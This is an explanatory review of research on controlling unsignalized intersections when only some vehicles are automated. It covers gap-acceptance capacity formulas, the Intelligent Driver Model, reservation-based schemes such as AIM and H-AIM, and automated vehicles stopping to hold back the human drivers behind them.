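# Controlling intersections without traffic signals when only some vehicles follow the controller

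## How intersections work without signals, and what a controller can command

An unsignalized intersection is a road junction without traffic lights. Drivers decide when to cross, and stop signs, yield signs or general rules of the road determine who goes first. According to Troutbeck and Brilon's *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, a chapter of a US federal monograph on traffic flow, this is the most common type of intersection.

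A computer program, the controller, can tell an automated vehicle when to stop at the intersection entrance and when to go. Much of the research assumes that the controller commands every vehicle and can therefore give each one its own time slot in the intersection. But automated vehicles will share the road for a long time with human drivers, whom the controller can't command. Engineers call this mixed traffic. How well can a controller run an intersection when it commands only some of the vehicles?

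Researchers give different reasons for studying intersections without signals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, point to storms and power shortages, which can leave intersections without working signals for days or weeks. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, treat the signal-free case as a step towards controlling vehicles and signals together, and do not propose replacing signals.

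### Eight streams

Where a north–south road crosses an east–west road and traffic keeps to the right, vehicles from each of the four directions go straight, turn left or turn right. A stream is all the traffic that enters from one direction and makes the same movement. For example, northbound vehicles, which enter from the south, form one stream if they turn left and another if they go straight. Wang and colleagues leave right turns out of their basic scheme because, in countries such as the United States and China, right-turning drivers usually do not have to wait for a green light and have little effect on other traffic. That leaves eight streams, four straight and four left-turning.

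Eight streams make 28 pairs. Only eight of those pairs can cross together:

- the two straight streams on the same road (northbound with southbound, eastbound with westbound);
- the two left-turning streams on the same road (again northbound with southbound, eastbound with westbound);
- the straight and the left-turning stream from the same direction, which gives one pair for each of the four directions.

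The other 20 pairs conflict. Sixteen of them combine a stream on the north–south road with a stream on the east–west road, and the remaining four combine a left turn with oncoming straight traffic. In most of the 20 pairs the two paths cross, but in a few they merge. For example, northbound straight traffic and eastbound left turns both leave by the northern exit. A conflict arises when two vehicles, one from each stream in such a pair, try to use the intersection at the same time.

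### How human drivers manage

At many unsignalized intersections, one road has priority. Drivers on this major road keep going, while drivers on the minor road face a stop or yield sign. Troutbeck and Brilon sort the traffic streams into four ranks. Straight traffic on the major road has rank 1 and yields to nobody. Left turns off the major road have rank 2 because they must yield to oncoming traffic. Straight traffic from the minor road has rank 3, and left turns from the minor road have rank 4 because they yield to all the others.

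A minor-road driver waits for a gap, meaning the time between one major-road vehicle and the next. Gap acceptance theory describes this driver with two numbers. The critical gap, $t_c$, is the shortest gap the driver will take. The follow-up time, $t_f$, is the time between one queued driver and the next when several use the same long gap. Observers can't measure a critical gap directly. They know only that it lies between the longest gap a driver refused and the gap the driver took, so they have to estimate the average from many drivers.

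From these two numbers follows the standard formula for the capacity of a minor road, the largest number of vehicles per hour that can leave it:

$$c = \frac{q\,e^{-q t_c/3600}}{1 - e^{-q t_f/3600}}$$

Here $q$ is the flow on the major road in vehicles per hour, and both times are in seconds. The US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) recommended this model, named after the German engineer Harders, as the basis for calculating capacity at two-way stops.

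A flow of $q$ vehicles an hour makes $q$ gaps an hour. If vehicles arrive at random, a share $e^{-qt/3600}$ of those gaps lasts at least $t$ seconds. One waiting vehicle needs a gap of $t_c$, and each additional vehicle needs another $t_f$. Adding up the shares of gaps long enough for at least one vehicle, at least two, and so on gives the fraction above.

If a major road carries 700 vehicles an hour and the critical gap is 6.5 seconds, about 28% of the gaps are long enough to use, or roughly 198 an hour. With a follow-up time of 4.0 seconds, each usable gap lets through 1.85 minor-road vehicles on average, so the minor road's capacity is about 366 vehicles an hour. If the major flow doubles to 1,400, that capacity drops to about 142 because long gaps become rare.

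The formula assumes that all drivers have the same critical gap and apply it consistently, which Troutbeck and Brilon acknowledge is unrealistic. Differences between drivers lower the true capacity and inconsistency within one driver raises it, so the net error is only a few percent. Ranks 3 and 4 need a larger correction because their drivers must also wait while higher-ranked vehicles are queuing. Engineers multiply the capacity of a rank 3 stream by the probability that no rank 2 vehicle is waiting, and apply a further reduction for rank 4.

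At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign, all streams have equal rank, and drivers take turns. Wu (2000), in *Determination of Capacity at All-Way Stop-Controlled (AWSC) Intersections*, compares the process to a zip: a vehicle from one stream passes through the shared patch of road, then a vehicle from another. Each car occupies that patch for about 3.6 seconds, so a single patch can handle around 1,000 cars an hour. The whole intersection can handle more because compatible streams can cross at the same time. Wu puts the maximum for an intersection with one lane on each approach at 1,500 to 1,900 cars an hour, excluding pedestrians.

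Pedestrians can greatly reduce the capacity of an all-way stop. In *Capacity Investigation of All-Way Stop-Controlled Intersections*, Doruk (2022) analysed four days of video from one all-way stop by a university campus in Bozeman, Montana. The whole intersection's average capacity was 892 or 782 vehicles an hour, depending on how busy periods were identified, and individual periods ranged from about 360 to 1,345. Queued vehicles on an approach left an average of 13.2 seconds apart when people were on the crosswalks and 8.1 seconds apart when there were no pedestrians. In the journal version, *Capacity at All-Way Stop Control Intersections*, Al-Kaisy and Doruk (2023) also attribute most of the variation in capacity to pedestrians.

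Older measurements are much higher. Doruk's review cites capacities of up to 1,900 vehicles an hour from Hebert's 1963 study in the Chicago area, and a peak flow of 2,016 that Kyte and Marek recorded in 1989. Those studies paid little attention to pedestrians. Doruk also counted only periods when the intersection stayed busy for at least a minute, which excludes short bursts. Measurements from one campus junction can't establish a typical figure, but a single-lane all-way stop probably handles well over 1,000 vehicles an hour when there are few pedestrians, and rather fewer when there are many.

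### What the controller can and cannot do

A controlled vehicle is an automated vehicle that follows the intersection controller. Wang and colleagues call it a "robot vehicle" (RV), Yan and Wu call it an "autonomous vehicle" (AV), and many other authors call it a "connected and autonomous vehicle" (CAV), where "connected" means the vehicle exchanges radio messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment.

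The commands can be very simple. In Wang and colleagues' system, a controlled vehicle starts to follow the controller at the edge of the control zone, 30 metres before the intersection, and is told either Go or Stop. On Go, it accelerates as hard as it can. On Stop, it brakes at the rate $v^2/2d$, where $v$ is its speed and $d$ its distance from the entrance, so that it comes to rest exactly at the entrance. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and 30 metres away would brake at about 1.7 m/s², which is gentle. If a collision threatens, an automatic emergency brake overrides the command. Yan and Wu's controller instead chooses every half second whether a vehicle speeds up, holds its current speed or slows down.

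In both of these systems, every controlled vehicle runs its own copy of the same policy, the trained rule that turns what the vehicle observes into an action. The controller therefore doesn't have to be one computer at the roadside.

The controller cannot command a human-driven vehicle. It can observe the vehicle through the sensors of nearby controlled vehicles and try to predict when the vehicle will reach the intersection. On a single-lane approach, it can also stop a controlled vehicle at the entrance, which holds everyone behind it. But if a human-driven vehicle has no controlled vehicle in front of it, the controller cannot stop it.

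Wang and colleagues estimate each queue from the positions of the controlled vehicles standing in it, so the estimate can be too low when most vehicles in the control zone have human drivers.

Much therefore depends on the penetration rate, the percentage of vehicles that are controlled. In the busiest of Yan and Wu's two-intersection simulations, about 30 vehicles are on the road at any moment, so a penetration rate of 10% means about three controlled vehicles across both intersections. The arrangement of controlled vehicles also matters. Yan and Wu normally space them evenly, so that at 50% every second vehicle in a lane is controlled. Real traffic would be less regular: if each vehicle had an independent 10% chance of being controlled, a run of 20 vehicles would contain no controlled vehicles about one time in eight.

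### How simulated drivers move

Nearly all the research takes place in simulation, with formulas determining how the human drivers behave. Most studies use the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following model that calculates a driver's acceleration from the driver's own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed between the two vehicles. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) presented the model and compared it with data from German freeways.

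$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the original freeway simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ | the driver's current speed | varies |
| $v_0$ | the speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $s$ | the gap to the vehicle ahead, bumper to bumper | varies |
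| $s^*$ | the gap the driver wants at this moment | follows from the second equation |
| $\Delta v$ | the driver's speed minus the speed of the vehicle ahead | varies |
| $a$ | the maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | a comfortable rate of braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $T$ | the time the driver likes to stay behind the vehicle ahead | 1.6 s |
| $s_0$ | the gap the driver keeps when standing in a queue | a few metres |
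| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration fades as speed nears $v_0$ | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe a driver alone on the road, who accelerates at the rate $a$ from rest and eases off near the desired speed. The last term represents braking, which is small when the actual gap is much larger than the desired gap and grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual gap.

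Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 metres per second and $s_0$ is 2 metres. The driver wants a gap of 18 metres behind a vehicle moving at the same speed. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, the last term of the second equation adds 45 metres, so the driver wants 63 metres and starts to brake early. This term keeps simulated drivers from running into the vehicle ahead.

The formula describes how one driver follows another along a single lane. It doesn't cover traffic from the side, so a researcher who wants simulated drivers to look for gaps or take turns has to model that behaviour separately. How closely real drivers match the formula at an intersection is a different question.

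Researchers usually simulate this traffic in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a free, open-source program that tracks the position and speed of every vehicle on a map of lanes. In Yan and Wu's experiments, it advances in half-second steps. At each step, the policy sets the accelerations of the controlled vehicles, the Intelligent Driver Model with some random noise sets those of the human-driven ones, and SUMO applies them and computes each vehicle's new position. In simulation, a researcher can rerun the same traffic at 10%, 50% or 100% penetration.

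### Waiting time, delay and throughput

Studies measure performance in different ways that are easy to confuse. Waiting time is the time a vehicle stands still near the intersection. Delay is the travel time beyond what the trip would take on an empty road. Throughput is the number of vehicles that cross the intersection in a given period. Yan and Wu measure it as outflow, the number of vehicles leaving the simulated roads per hour.

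Suppose a trip through the intersection takes 20 seconds on an empty road. One car brakes, stands for 12 seconds, pulls away and finishes after 40 seconds. Its waiting time is 12 seconds and its delay is 20 seconds. A second car slows early for the queue, never stops, and finishes after 32 seconds. Its delay is 12 seconds and its waiting time is zero. If these are the only two cars to leave in that minute, the throughput is two vehicles a minute, or 120 an hour. It would be the same if both cars had driven through without slowing.

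When traffic is light enough for every vehicle to get through eventually, throughput equals the number of vehicles arriving, so it cannot be used to tell a good controller from a mediocre one. In heavy traffic, average waiting time can be misleading. Yan and Wu's simulation drops any vehicle that has no room to enter the road. This lowers throughput, but an average waiting time over the remaining vehicles would not count the dropped ones.

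## Reserving crossing time when human drivers cannot make reservations

An intersection can operate without making every vehicle stop if vehicles reserve their crossings in advance. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed such a system in 2004, later known as Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM). They designed it for roads where every vehicle is automated, and then had to adapt it to include human drivers.

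### How a reservation works

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, compare the system to booking a hotel room. A guest states when they will arrive, how much space they need and how long they will stay, and the hotel accepts or refuses. At the intersection, the booking goes like this:

1. An approaching vehicle sends the controller a request by radio. The request gives the vehicle's expected arrival time and speed, its size, how hard it can accelerate and brake, and the direction it wants to take.
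2. The controller simulates the vehicle's path over a grid of square tiles that covers the intersection (24 by 24 tiles in the main experiments). For each moment of the crossing, it works out which tiles the vehicle would occupy, including a safety margin.
3. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the controller rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also tells the vehicle how to accelerate inside the intersection.
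4. A rejected vehicle slows down and asks again, usually within half a second. No vehicle may enter without a reservation.
5. After crossing, the vehicle reports that it has left.

The controller handles requests in the order they arrive, or "first come, first served" (FCFS). It tries each request twice, first with the vehicle accelerating as hard as it can and then with the vehicle holding its speed. It rejects constant-speed crossings at 10 metres per second or less because a slow vehicle would occupy its tiles for too long. A lost radio message causes delay but no danger, since a vehicle that receives no confirmation doesn't enter.

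If the controller handles requests in the order they arrive, a vehicle far back in a lane may reserve tiles that the front vehicle needs, then be unable to use them because the front vehicle is in the way. The controller therefore estimates each requesting vehicle's distance by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until its arrival. After rejecting a request, it rejects requests from vehicles farther back in that lane until it has granted a reservation to a vehicle in the lane that is at least as close as the rejected one.

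When every vehicle followed the controller in Dresner and Stone's simulation, the average delay in heavy traffic reached only about 0.35 seconds, whereas traffic lights cause delays of tens of seconds. The simulated intersection had three lanes on each approach and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h).

### One driver without a reservation

Two cars, each 5 metres long and travelling at 15 metres per second, are approaching a tile 3 metres square where their paths cross. Each car travels 8 metres from when its front reaches the tile to when its rear leaves, so it needs the tile for about half a second. The northbound car sends its request first and reserves the tile from second 10.0 to second 10.5. The eastbound car requests it from 10.3, but the controller rejects the request, so the car slows slightly and reserves the tile from 10.7. Ignoring safety margins, the eastbound car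 reaches the tile a fifth of a second after the northbound car leaves it.

If a human drives the eastbound car, the controller receives no request from it and leaves the northbound reservation in place. If the driver reaches the tile at second 10.3, the cars collide. The northbound car doesn't try to brake, because Dresner and Stone's vehicles normally ignore other vehicles they detect inside the intersection. Otherwise they would brake at every planned near miss. If the driver instead waits for permission to cross, permission never comes, and everyone behind in the lane is stuck too.

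The controller could keep the tile free for as long as the driver might need it. But if it can predict the driver's arrival only to within three seconds either way, it has to block the tile for about 6.5 seconds, long enough for a dozen controlled cars to cross it. It also doesn't know which way the driver will turn, so it has to block the tiles for every possible turn.

A single vehicle that departs from the plan can cause a large crash. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a controlled vehicle that stopped suddenly in heavy traffic. This fault differs from an unexpected human driver but creates a similar obstacle. With six lanes on each approach and no emergency measures, more than 70 vehicles crashed, and collisions were still happening a minute later. The average fell to about three vehicles when the controller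 stopped granting reservations after the first crash, even if no vehicle received the controller's warning. When every vehicle received the warning and began reacting to its sensors again, most incidents involved only the first vehicle.

### Traffic lights for the human drivers

*Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) keeps ordinary traffic lights for human drivers while controlled vehicles continue to send reservation requests. In this system, called FCFS-LIGHT, the controller checks which colour the vehicle's own light will show when it arrives. It confirms the reservation if the light will be green and rejects it if the light will be yellow. If the light will be red, the controller simulates the crossing and confirms the reservation if all the necessary tiles are free.

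Vehicles crossing on red cannot reserve any tile in the path of a lane with a green or yellow light. The controller doesn't know where human drivers are, so it assumes they are everywhere they could be. This protects human drivers who obey the lights, but it wastes space because an empty green lane blocks as many tiles as a full one.

The amount of space left depends on the light pattern, and Dresner and Stone tried two. In the all-lanes pattern, each approach in turn gets a green light in all its lanes. When northbound traffic may go straight and turn left, each of the six straight and left-turning streams from the other approaches conflicts with at least one of those movements, so controlled vehicles facing a red light can only turn right.

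In the single-lane pattern, only one lane at a time has a green light. When only northbound straight traffic has a green light, southbound straight traffic and northbound left turns don't cross its path, so controlled vehicles in those streams can reserve a crossing. When only a right-turn lane has a green light, nearly the whole intersection is available. But human drivers wait much longer for a green light. With three lanes on each of four approaches and equal green times, each lane has a green light for a twelfth of the cycle instead of a quarter.

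### Steady improvement, or none below 90%

In the 2007 simulations, average delay fell at every stage as controlled vehicles replaced human-driven ones. Dresner and Stone used the all-lanes pattern until 90% of vehicles were controlled, and the single-lane pattern above that. They concluded that cities and car owners would have a reason to adopt the system at every stage, and nobody would have a reason to oppose it.

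Ten years later, Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, described the same results much less favourably. They wrote that AIM gives "little or no improvement" over traffic signals below 90% penetration. This was a serious problem for a system meant to ease the transition, because a forecast they cited put 90% penetration no earlier than 2045.

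The two accounts can both be right, because the first concerns the direction of the change and the second its size. At penetrations below 90%, delay fell, but only slightly. Sharon and Stone attribute this small gain to controlled vehicles turning right on red. The simulated human drivers had to wait for green, but drivers in the United States can generally turn right on red if the way is clear. If the simulated drivers could too, the gain might disappear.

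Au, Zhang and Stone, in *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2015 book chapter, give another reason for the weak results. A controlled vehicle behind a human driver at a red light can't use a reservation, because the human driver blocks the lane. If each vehicle independently has a probability $p$ of being controlled, the average number of controlled vehicles ahead of the first human driver in a lane is

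$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives one vehicle at 50% penetration, four at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. Long runs of vehicles that can cross on red therefore appear only when almost every vehicle is controlled.

The switch to the single-lane pattern also contributed to the sharp drop in delay in the 2007 results, but it can't be the only cause. Au and colleagues kept the same six-phase signal plan at every penetration rate and still found that delay fell rapidly above 90%.

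The single-lane pattern achieved its gain by putting the remaining human drivers at a disadvantage. When 95% of vehicles could make reservations, human drivers waited much longer than the average vehicle, and in lighter traffic they waited longer than they would have at an ordinary signal. In heavy traffic they waited less than at an ordinary signal, which could not handle that many vehicles. Dresner and Stone argue that the large benefit to the other 95% far outweighs the harm to human drivers. That may be true on average, but the longer waits undercut the claim that nobody would have a reason to object.

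### Hybrid AIM: blocking only the paths that human drivers may use

Sharon and Stone's system, Hybrid AIM (H-AIM), is designed to use the space that goes unused when green lanes are empty. It adds sensors, such as cameras, radar or wire loops in the road, to detect vehicles approaching in each lane. A path through the intersection is a green path if the signal currently allows human drivers to use it, and an *active* green path if a human-driven vehicle is also on it or in the lane leading to it. Every green path blocks a reservation under FCFS-LIGHT, but only active ones do under H-AIM. H-AIM can therefore approve any request that FCFS-LIGHT would approve, and some that it would refuse.

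The sensors detect vehicles but not whether a human is driving them. For each lane, the controller therefore compares the number of vehicles detected, $v$, with the number of different vehicles that have sent requests, $r$. If $v > r$, it assumes the lane contains a human driver.

Suppose a lane contains $c$ controlled vehicles and $h$ human-driven ones. The sensors count $v = c + h$. Human-driven vehicles send no requests, so $r$ is at most $c$. If $h$ is at least 1, $v$ is therefore greater than $r$, and the controller blocks the path. A lost request lowers $r$, so the controller may block a path unnecessarily, which can cause some delay but creates no danger.

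The argument depends on the sensors detecting every vehicle. If a lane has three controlled vehicles and one human driver, and a lorry hides the human driver's car from the camera, then $v = 3$ and $r = 3$, and the controller treats the lane as free of human drivers. The two counts must also cover the same stretch of road. A request from a controlled vehicle that the sensors haven't yet detected would raise $r$ but not $v$, so the counts could match even though a human driver is closer to the intersection. In their simulations, Sharon and Stone refused reservations to enter the intersection more than 3.5 seconds ahead, so that the sensors had time to detect all approaching human drivers.

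Lane changes can make the controller's count of human drivers in each lane out of date. If the left-turn lane is empty, the controller can let a controlled vehicle cross that lane's green path. A human driver might then move into the lane from the next one and turn left into the reserved tiles. Sharon and Stone therefore forbid human drivers to change lanes within the range of the sensors. At 25 metres per second, a driver 3.5 seconds from the intersection is almost 90 metres away, so the ban has to cover at least that distance, which makes it hard to follow for drivers who are still looking for their turning lane.

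### Who benefits at 1% penetration

Sharon and Stone simulated a four-way intersection with three lanes on each approach and a signal with a fixed six-phase cycle. In each direction, 60% of vehicles went straight, 20% turned left and 20% turned right. Human drivers could turn right on red. Sharon and Stone tested penetration rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and averaged each result over 20 simulated hours. They used the same signal without reservations as the baseline.

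Both controlled and human-driven vehicles had lower average delays with H-AIM when both followed the same lane rules. The paper's main claim is only that H-AIM can reduce the delay of controlled vehicles, even when they make up just 1% of traffic. At a smaller three-way intersection with that share of controlled vehicles, human drivers' delays were about the same with and without H-AIM.

Controlled vehicles usually benefited most when human drivers could make only one movement from each lane and controlled vehicles had a wider choice. This arrangement reduced the number of green paths that could block a reservation. At the four-way intersection, however, it worked poorly for human drivers in medium and heavy traffic.

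Throughput changed very little at low penetration. With an arrival rate of 600 vehicles an hour in each lane and one permitted movement per lane, 4,989 vehicles an hour crossed with the signal alone. H-AIM raised this to 5,013 at 1% penetration, 5,065 at 10% and 5,367 at 50%. Allowing all drivers more turning options from some lanes raised throughput far more, to 6,242 without any controlled vehicles. Sharon and Stone conclude that H-AIM doesn't reduce congestion until penetration exceeds 10%.

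The U.S. Department of Transportation lists a result from a Texas research programme in which throughput was 3% higher than with a traditional signal when 10% of vehicles were controlled. Sharon and Stone's results include a gain of that size, in very heavy traffic and with the wider choice of lanes for controlled vehicles. The same programme funded their work, so the two figures probably aren't independent.

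Researchers disagree about whether controlled vehicles should have an advantage. Sharon and Stone list it as a design goal, because shorter waits would encourage people to switch to vehicles expected to be safer and more efficient. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues instead for sharing the benefits evenly, because such an advantage could turn the public against automated vehicles and because human drivers mind stopping and waiting more than passengers do.

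### Signals that adjust to traffic

The signal in Sharon and Stone's comparison ran on fixed times, but many busy intersections have signals that respond to traffic. An actuated signal extends a green light when more vehicles approach, up to a maximum. An adaptive signal also adjusts its time limits to recent traffic. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) extended H-AIM to work with these signals.

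H-AIM needs advance information about which lights will be green, which is hard to provide when green lights vary in length. Suppose a green light lasts between 5 and 12 seconds, followed by 4 seconds of yellow and 3 of red. The next phase can begin between second 12 and second 19 and, if it has the same limits, end between second 24 and second 38. The extended controller calculates the earliest and latest times for each phase and treats its paths as green whenever they might be. It must block more time for vehicles that book further ahead.

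Adaptive timing could also change these limits after the controller has approved a reservation, so the controller locks the relevant limits until the vehicle has crossed. It also restricts how far ahead vehicles can book, because otherwise a steady flow of reservations could keep the limits locked forever.

Parks-Young and Sharon (2022, *Technical Report*) modelled three real intersections in Utah, using traffic counts from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. on one Friday in March 2019. Their figures below give the average delay in seconds for all vehicles. "Fixed" means the original H-AIM with fixed signal times, and "adjusting" means the extended version with an actuated and adaptive signal. A figure marked ≥ is a lower bound, because queues sometimes left no room for new vehicles to enter the simulation.

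| Penetration rate | State Street, fixed | State Street, adjusting | 900 East, fixed | 900 East, adjusting | 5600 West, fixed | 5600 West, adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.6 | 30.0 | ≥83.1 | ≥32.5 | ≥95.6 | ≥33.5 |
| 1% | 42.4 | 29.8 | ≥81.3 | 32.7 | ≥93.7 | ≥33.7 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 28.4 | ≥68.2 | 29.5 | ≥84.9 | 30.9 |
| 20% | 39.4 | 26.8 | ≥56.2 | 27.2 | ≥76.5 | 28.1 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 21.8 | 32.4 | 20.5 | ≥42.4 | 21.0 |
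| 90% | 15.3 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The 0% row for the adjusting signal represents a modern intersection without reservations. The original H-AIM needed about 50% penetration to match it at 900 East and between 60% and 70% at the other two intersections. A city that replaced a modern signal with the original H-AIM would therefore make traffic worse for much of the transition.

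The extended version avoids this loss. When 1% of vehicles are controlled, its average delay is practically the same as without reservations. Parks-Young and Sharon report statistically significant reductions once more than 15% of vehicles are controlled, and at 50% the delay is between 27% and 37% lower. Even a small share of human drivers still causes delay, which averages 7 to 9 seconds when 90% of vehicles are controlled, compared with less than one second when all are.

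The Utah simulations also contradicted Sharon and Stone's advice to give controlled vehicles a wider choice of lanes. At 900 East, with fixed signal times, the wider choice raised the average delay from at least 83 seconds with no controlled vehicles to at least 109 seconds when 20% of vehicles were controlled. One cause was controlled vehicles trying to turn left from a lane where human drivers could only go straight. Oncoming human drivers prevented these vehicles from getting a reservation, so they held up everyone behind them.

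Two such vehicles facing each other could deadlock if a human driver was waiting behind each one. The controller could detect a human driver in each lane, but not that the driver was stuck behind another vehicle, so it kept both straight paths blocked until the lights changed. Parks-Young and Sharon recommend the same lane rules for everyone.

These simulations simplify traffic in some ways that favor the system. The human drivers obey every signal and approach the intersection much as controlled vehicles do, and there are no pedestrians. The system also still bans lane changes, and Parks-Young and Sharon suggest enforcing the ban with a physical barrier.

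### Letting some human drivers make reservations

Au and colleagues instead tried to reduce the number of drivers who can't reserve. Their Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management (SemiAIM) is for cars that have a radio and perhaps cruise control but still need a human driver. The driver presses a button to request a crossing. When an indicator shows that the controller has approved the request, the driver presses a button again to hand over whatever the car can do by itself. A car with cruise control manages its speed while the driver steers.

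Such a car can't promise to follow an exact path, so the controller reserves tiles for all the paths that it might take. The number of tiles depends on the equipment:

- A car with only a radio reserves an entire row of tiles across the intersection.
- A car with simple cruise control asks to cross at constant speed, which takes fewer tiles.
- A car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, can ask to follow an automated or semi-autonomous vehicle through the intersection.

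In simulations with 360 vehicles an hour in each lane, replacing human-driven cars with semi-autonomous ones reduced the average delay from 39.9 to 22.4 seconds. Below a 40% share of traffic, semi-autonomous cars performed about as well as fully automated ones, but above that they fell increasingly behind. Cars with either kind of cruise control did slightly better than cars with only a radio. Au and colleagues attribute the small difference to the simulated drivers, who control their cars very well. Real drivers might need wider safety margins, which would use up more tiles.

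A semi-autonomous car that can't get a reservation stops, and its driver then follows the traffic signal. Drivers of ordinary cars always depend on the signal. FCFS-LIGHT and both versions of H-AIM also need a working signal to show human drivers when to cross. If the controller kept all the lights red and relied on reservations alone, human drivers would wait indefinitely.

None of these systems can therefore manage mixed traffic at an intersection that has no signal, or where a storm has cut the power. Later researchers replaced the signal with controlled vehicles that stop at the entrance and hold back the human drivers queuing behind them.

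## How a stopped controlled vehicle holds back the drivers behind it

On a single-lane road, a controlled vehicle that stops at the entrance to an intersection holds back the human drivers behind it. When the controller lets that vehicle go, those drivers can follow it across.

*Mixed-Traffic Intersection Management Utilizing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles as Traffic Regulators* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four controlled vehicles, A to D, and one human-driven vehicle, E, directly behind A. In the paper's experiments, vehicles cross one second apart when no human driver is first in any lane, and three seconds apart when one is, because the others must allow for what that driver might do. Suppose all five vehicles are waiting and only one can enter at a time. If A goes first and E goes last, the fifth vehicle enters 12 seconds after the first. If A waits until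 B, C and D have gone, E isn't first in its lane while they cross, and the fifth vehicle enters six seconds after the first. E could save the same time by following A at once, but the controller can't order E to do that.

With four lanes of five vehicles each, controlling half of the vehicles worked about as well as controlling all of them. The controlled vehicles waited longer than the human-driven ones because they were used to block the drivers behind them. Chen and colleagues argue that good results when few vehicles are automated give people a reason to adopt automated vehicles early. But the owners of the blocking vehicles wait longer for a benefit that all traffic shares. Sharon and Stone designed H-AIM to give automated vehicles the shorter waits instead.

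Chen and colleagues took the idea from an experiment with real cars. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), a single automated vehicle controlled the flow of at least 20 human-driven vehicles around it and reduced their hard braking. That experiment smoothed moving traffic and did not involve an intersection.

### Chains

Yan and Wu divide the vehicles in each lane into chains. A chain is a controlled vehicle and the human-driven vehicles behind it, up to the next controlled vehicle. Any human-driven vehicles ahead of the first controlled vehicle in the lane form a "half-chain", which has no leader.

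A lane might contain, from front to back, the vehicles H H C H H H C C H, where C is controlled and H is human-driven. The first two vehicles are a half-chain, which the controller can't stop. Behind them are chains of four, one and two vehicles, each led by a controlled vehicle. Once the controller releases the first leader, it can't stop the lane again until the second leader reaches the entrance, so all four vehicles in the first chain may cross.

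Suppose each vehicle has an independent probability $p$ of being controlled. At least $k$ human drivers follow a released leader if the next $k$ vehicles are all human-driven, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Adding this up for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ gives the average number of human-driven vehicles between two controlled ones:

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Penetration rate | Average number of followers | Chance of at least five followers |
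|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 77% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.001% |

If queued vehicles enter the intersection two seconds apart, an average chain takes 40 seconds to enter at 5% penetration, about 7 seconds at 30%, and just over 3 seconds at 60%. At 5%, the controller can still hold a lane once a leader reaches the front, but after releasing that leader it may have no control over the lane for most of a minute.

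### Getting a leader to the front of every lane

To stop all traffic at an intersection with four single-lane approaches, the controller needs a controlled vehicle at the front of each. If the four front vehicles are a random sample of traffic, the chance of this at penetration $p$ is $p^4$, or about 1% at 33% penetration, 13% at 60% and 66% at 90%.

In practice the controller does much better, because the front vehicles don't remain a random sample. Human drivers at the front leave when they find an opening, but a controlled vehicle that reaches the front can stay there. After up to $k$ human drivers have left each approach, an approach has a controlled leader if at least one of its first $k+1$ vehicles was controlled. For $n$ lanes, the chance that all of them have one is

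$$\left[1-(1-p)^{k+1}\right]^n$$

| Penetration rate | Four lanes, at first | Four lanes, after up to two leave each | Four lanes, after up to five leave each | Twelve lanes, after up to five leave each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 33% | 1% | 25% | 69% | 33% |
| 60% | 13% | 77% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 66% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

This calculation assumes that every lane has a long enough queue and that the human drivers at the front get across without trouble. It also leaves out the time the controlled vehicles spend waiting for the last lane to get a leader.

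The controller also doesn't need to hold every lane. Empty lanes don't need a controlled vehicle, and if nobody turns, northbound and southbound traffic can cross while controlled vehicles hold only the eastbound and westbound lanes. If both of those lanes have traffic, the chance that each starts with a controlled vehicle is $p^2$, which is 11% at 33% penetration and 36% at 60%.

Extra lanes make control harder because a stopped vehicle blocks only its own lane. Stopping all traffic at an intersection with three lanes on each of four approaches requires a controlled vehicle at the front of each of the 12 lanes. The chance that the first vehicle in every lane is controlled is 0.2% at 60% penetration and 28% at 90%. Spreading the same traffic over more lanes also means that fewer vehicles arrive in each lane per minute, so the next controlled vehicle takes longer to arrive.

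### Taking turns without being taught

Yan and Wu tested whether controlled vehicles could learn to use this kind of blocking by trial and error. Their simulated roads have one lane in each direction, and no vehicles turn. Traffic arrives on two crossing lanes at what they call a two-way intersection, and on four lanes at a four-way intersection. Most of the tests used two two-way intersections in a row, with 400 to 1,000 vehicles an hour arriving in each lane. They trained one policy for each penetration rate, using 16 combinations of traffic levels.

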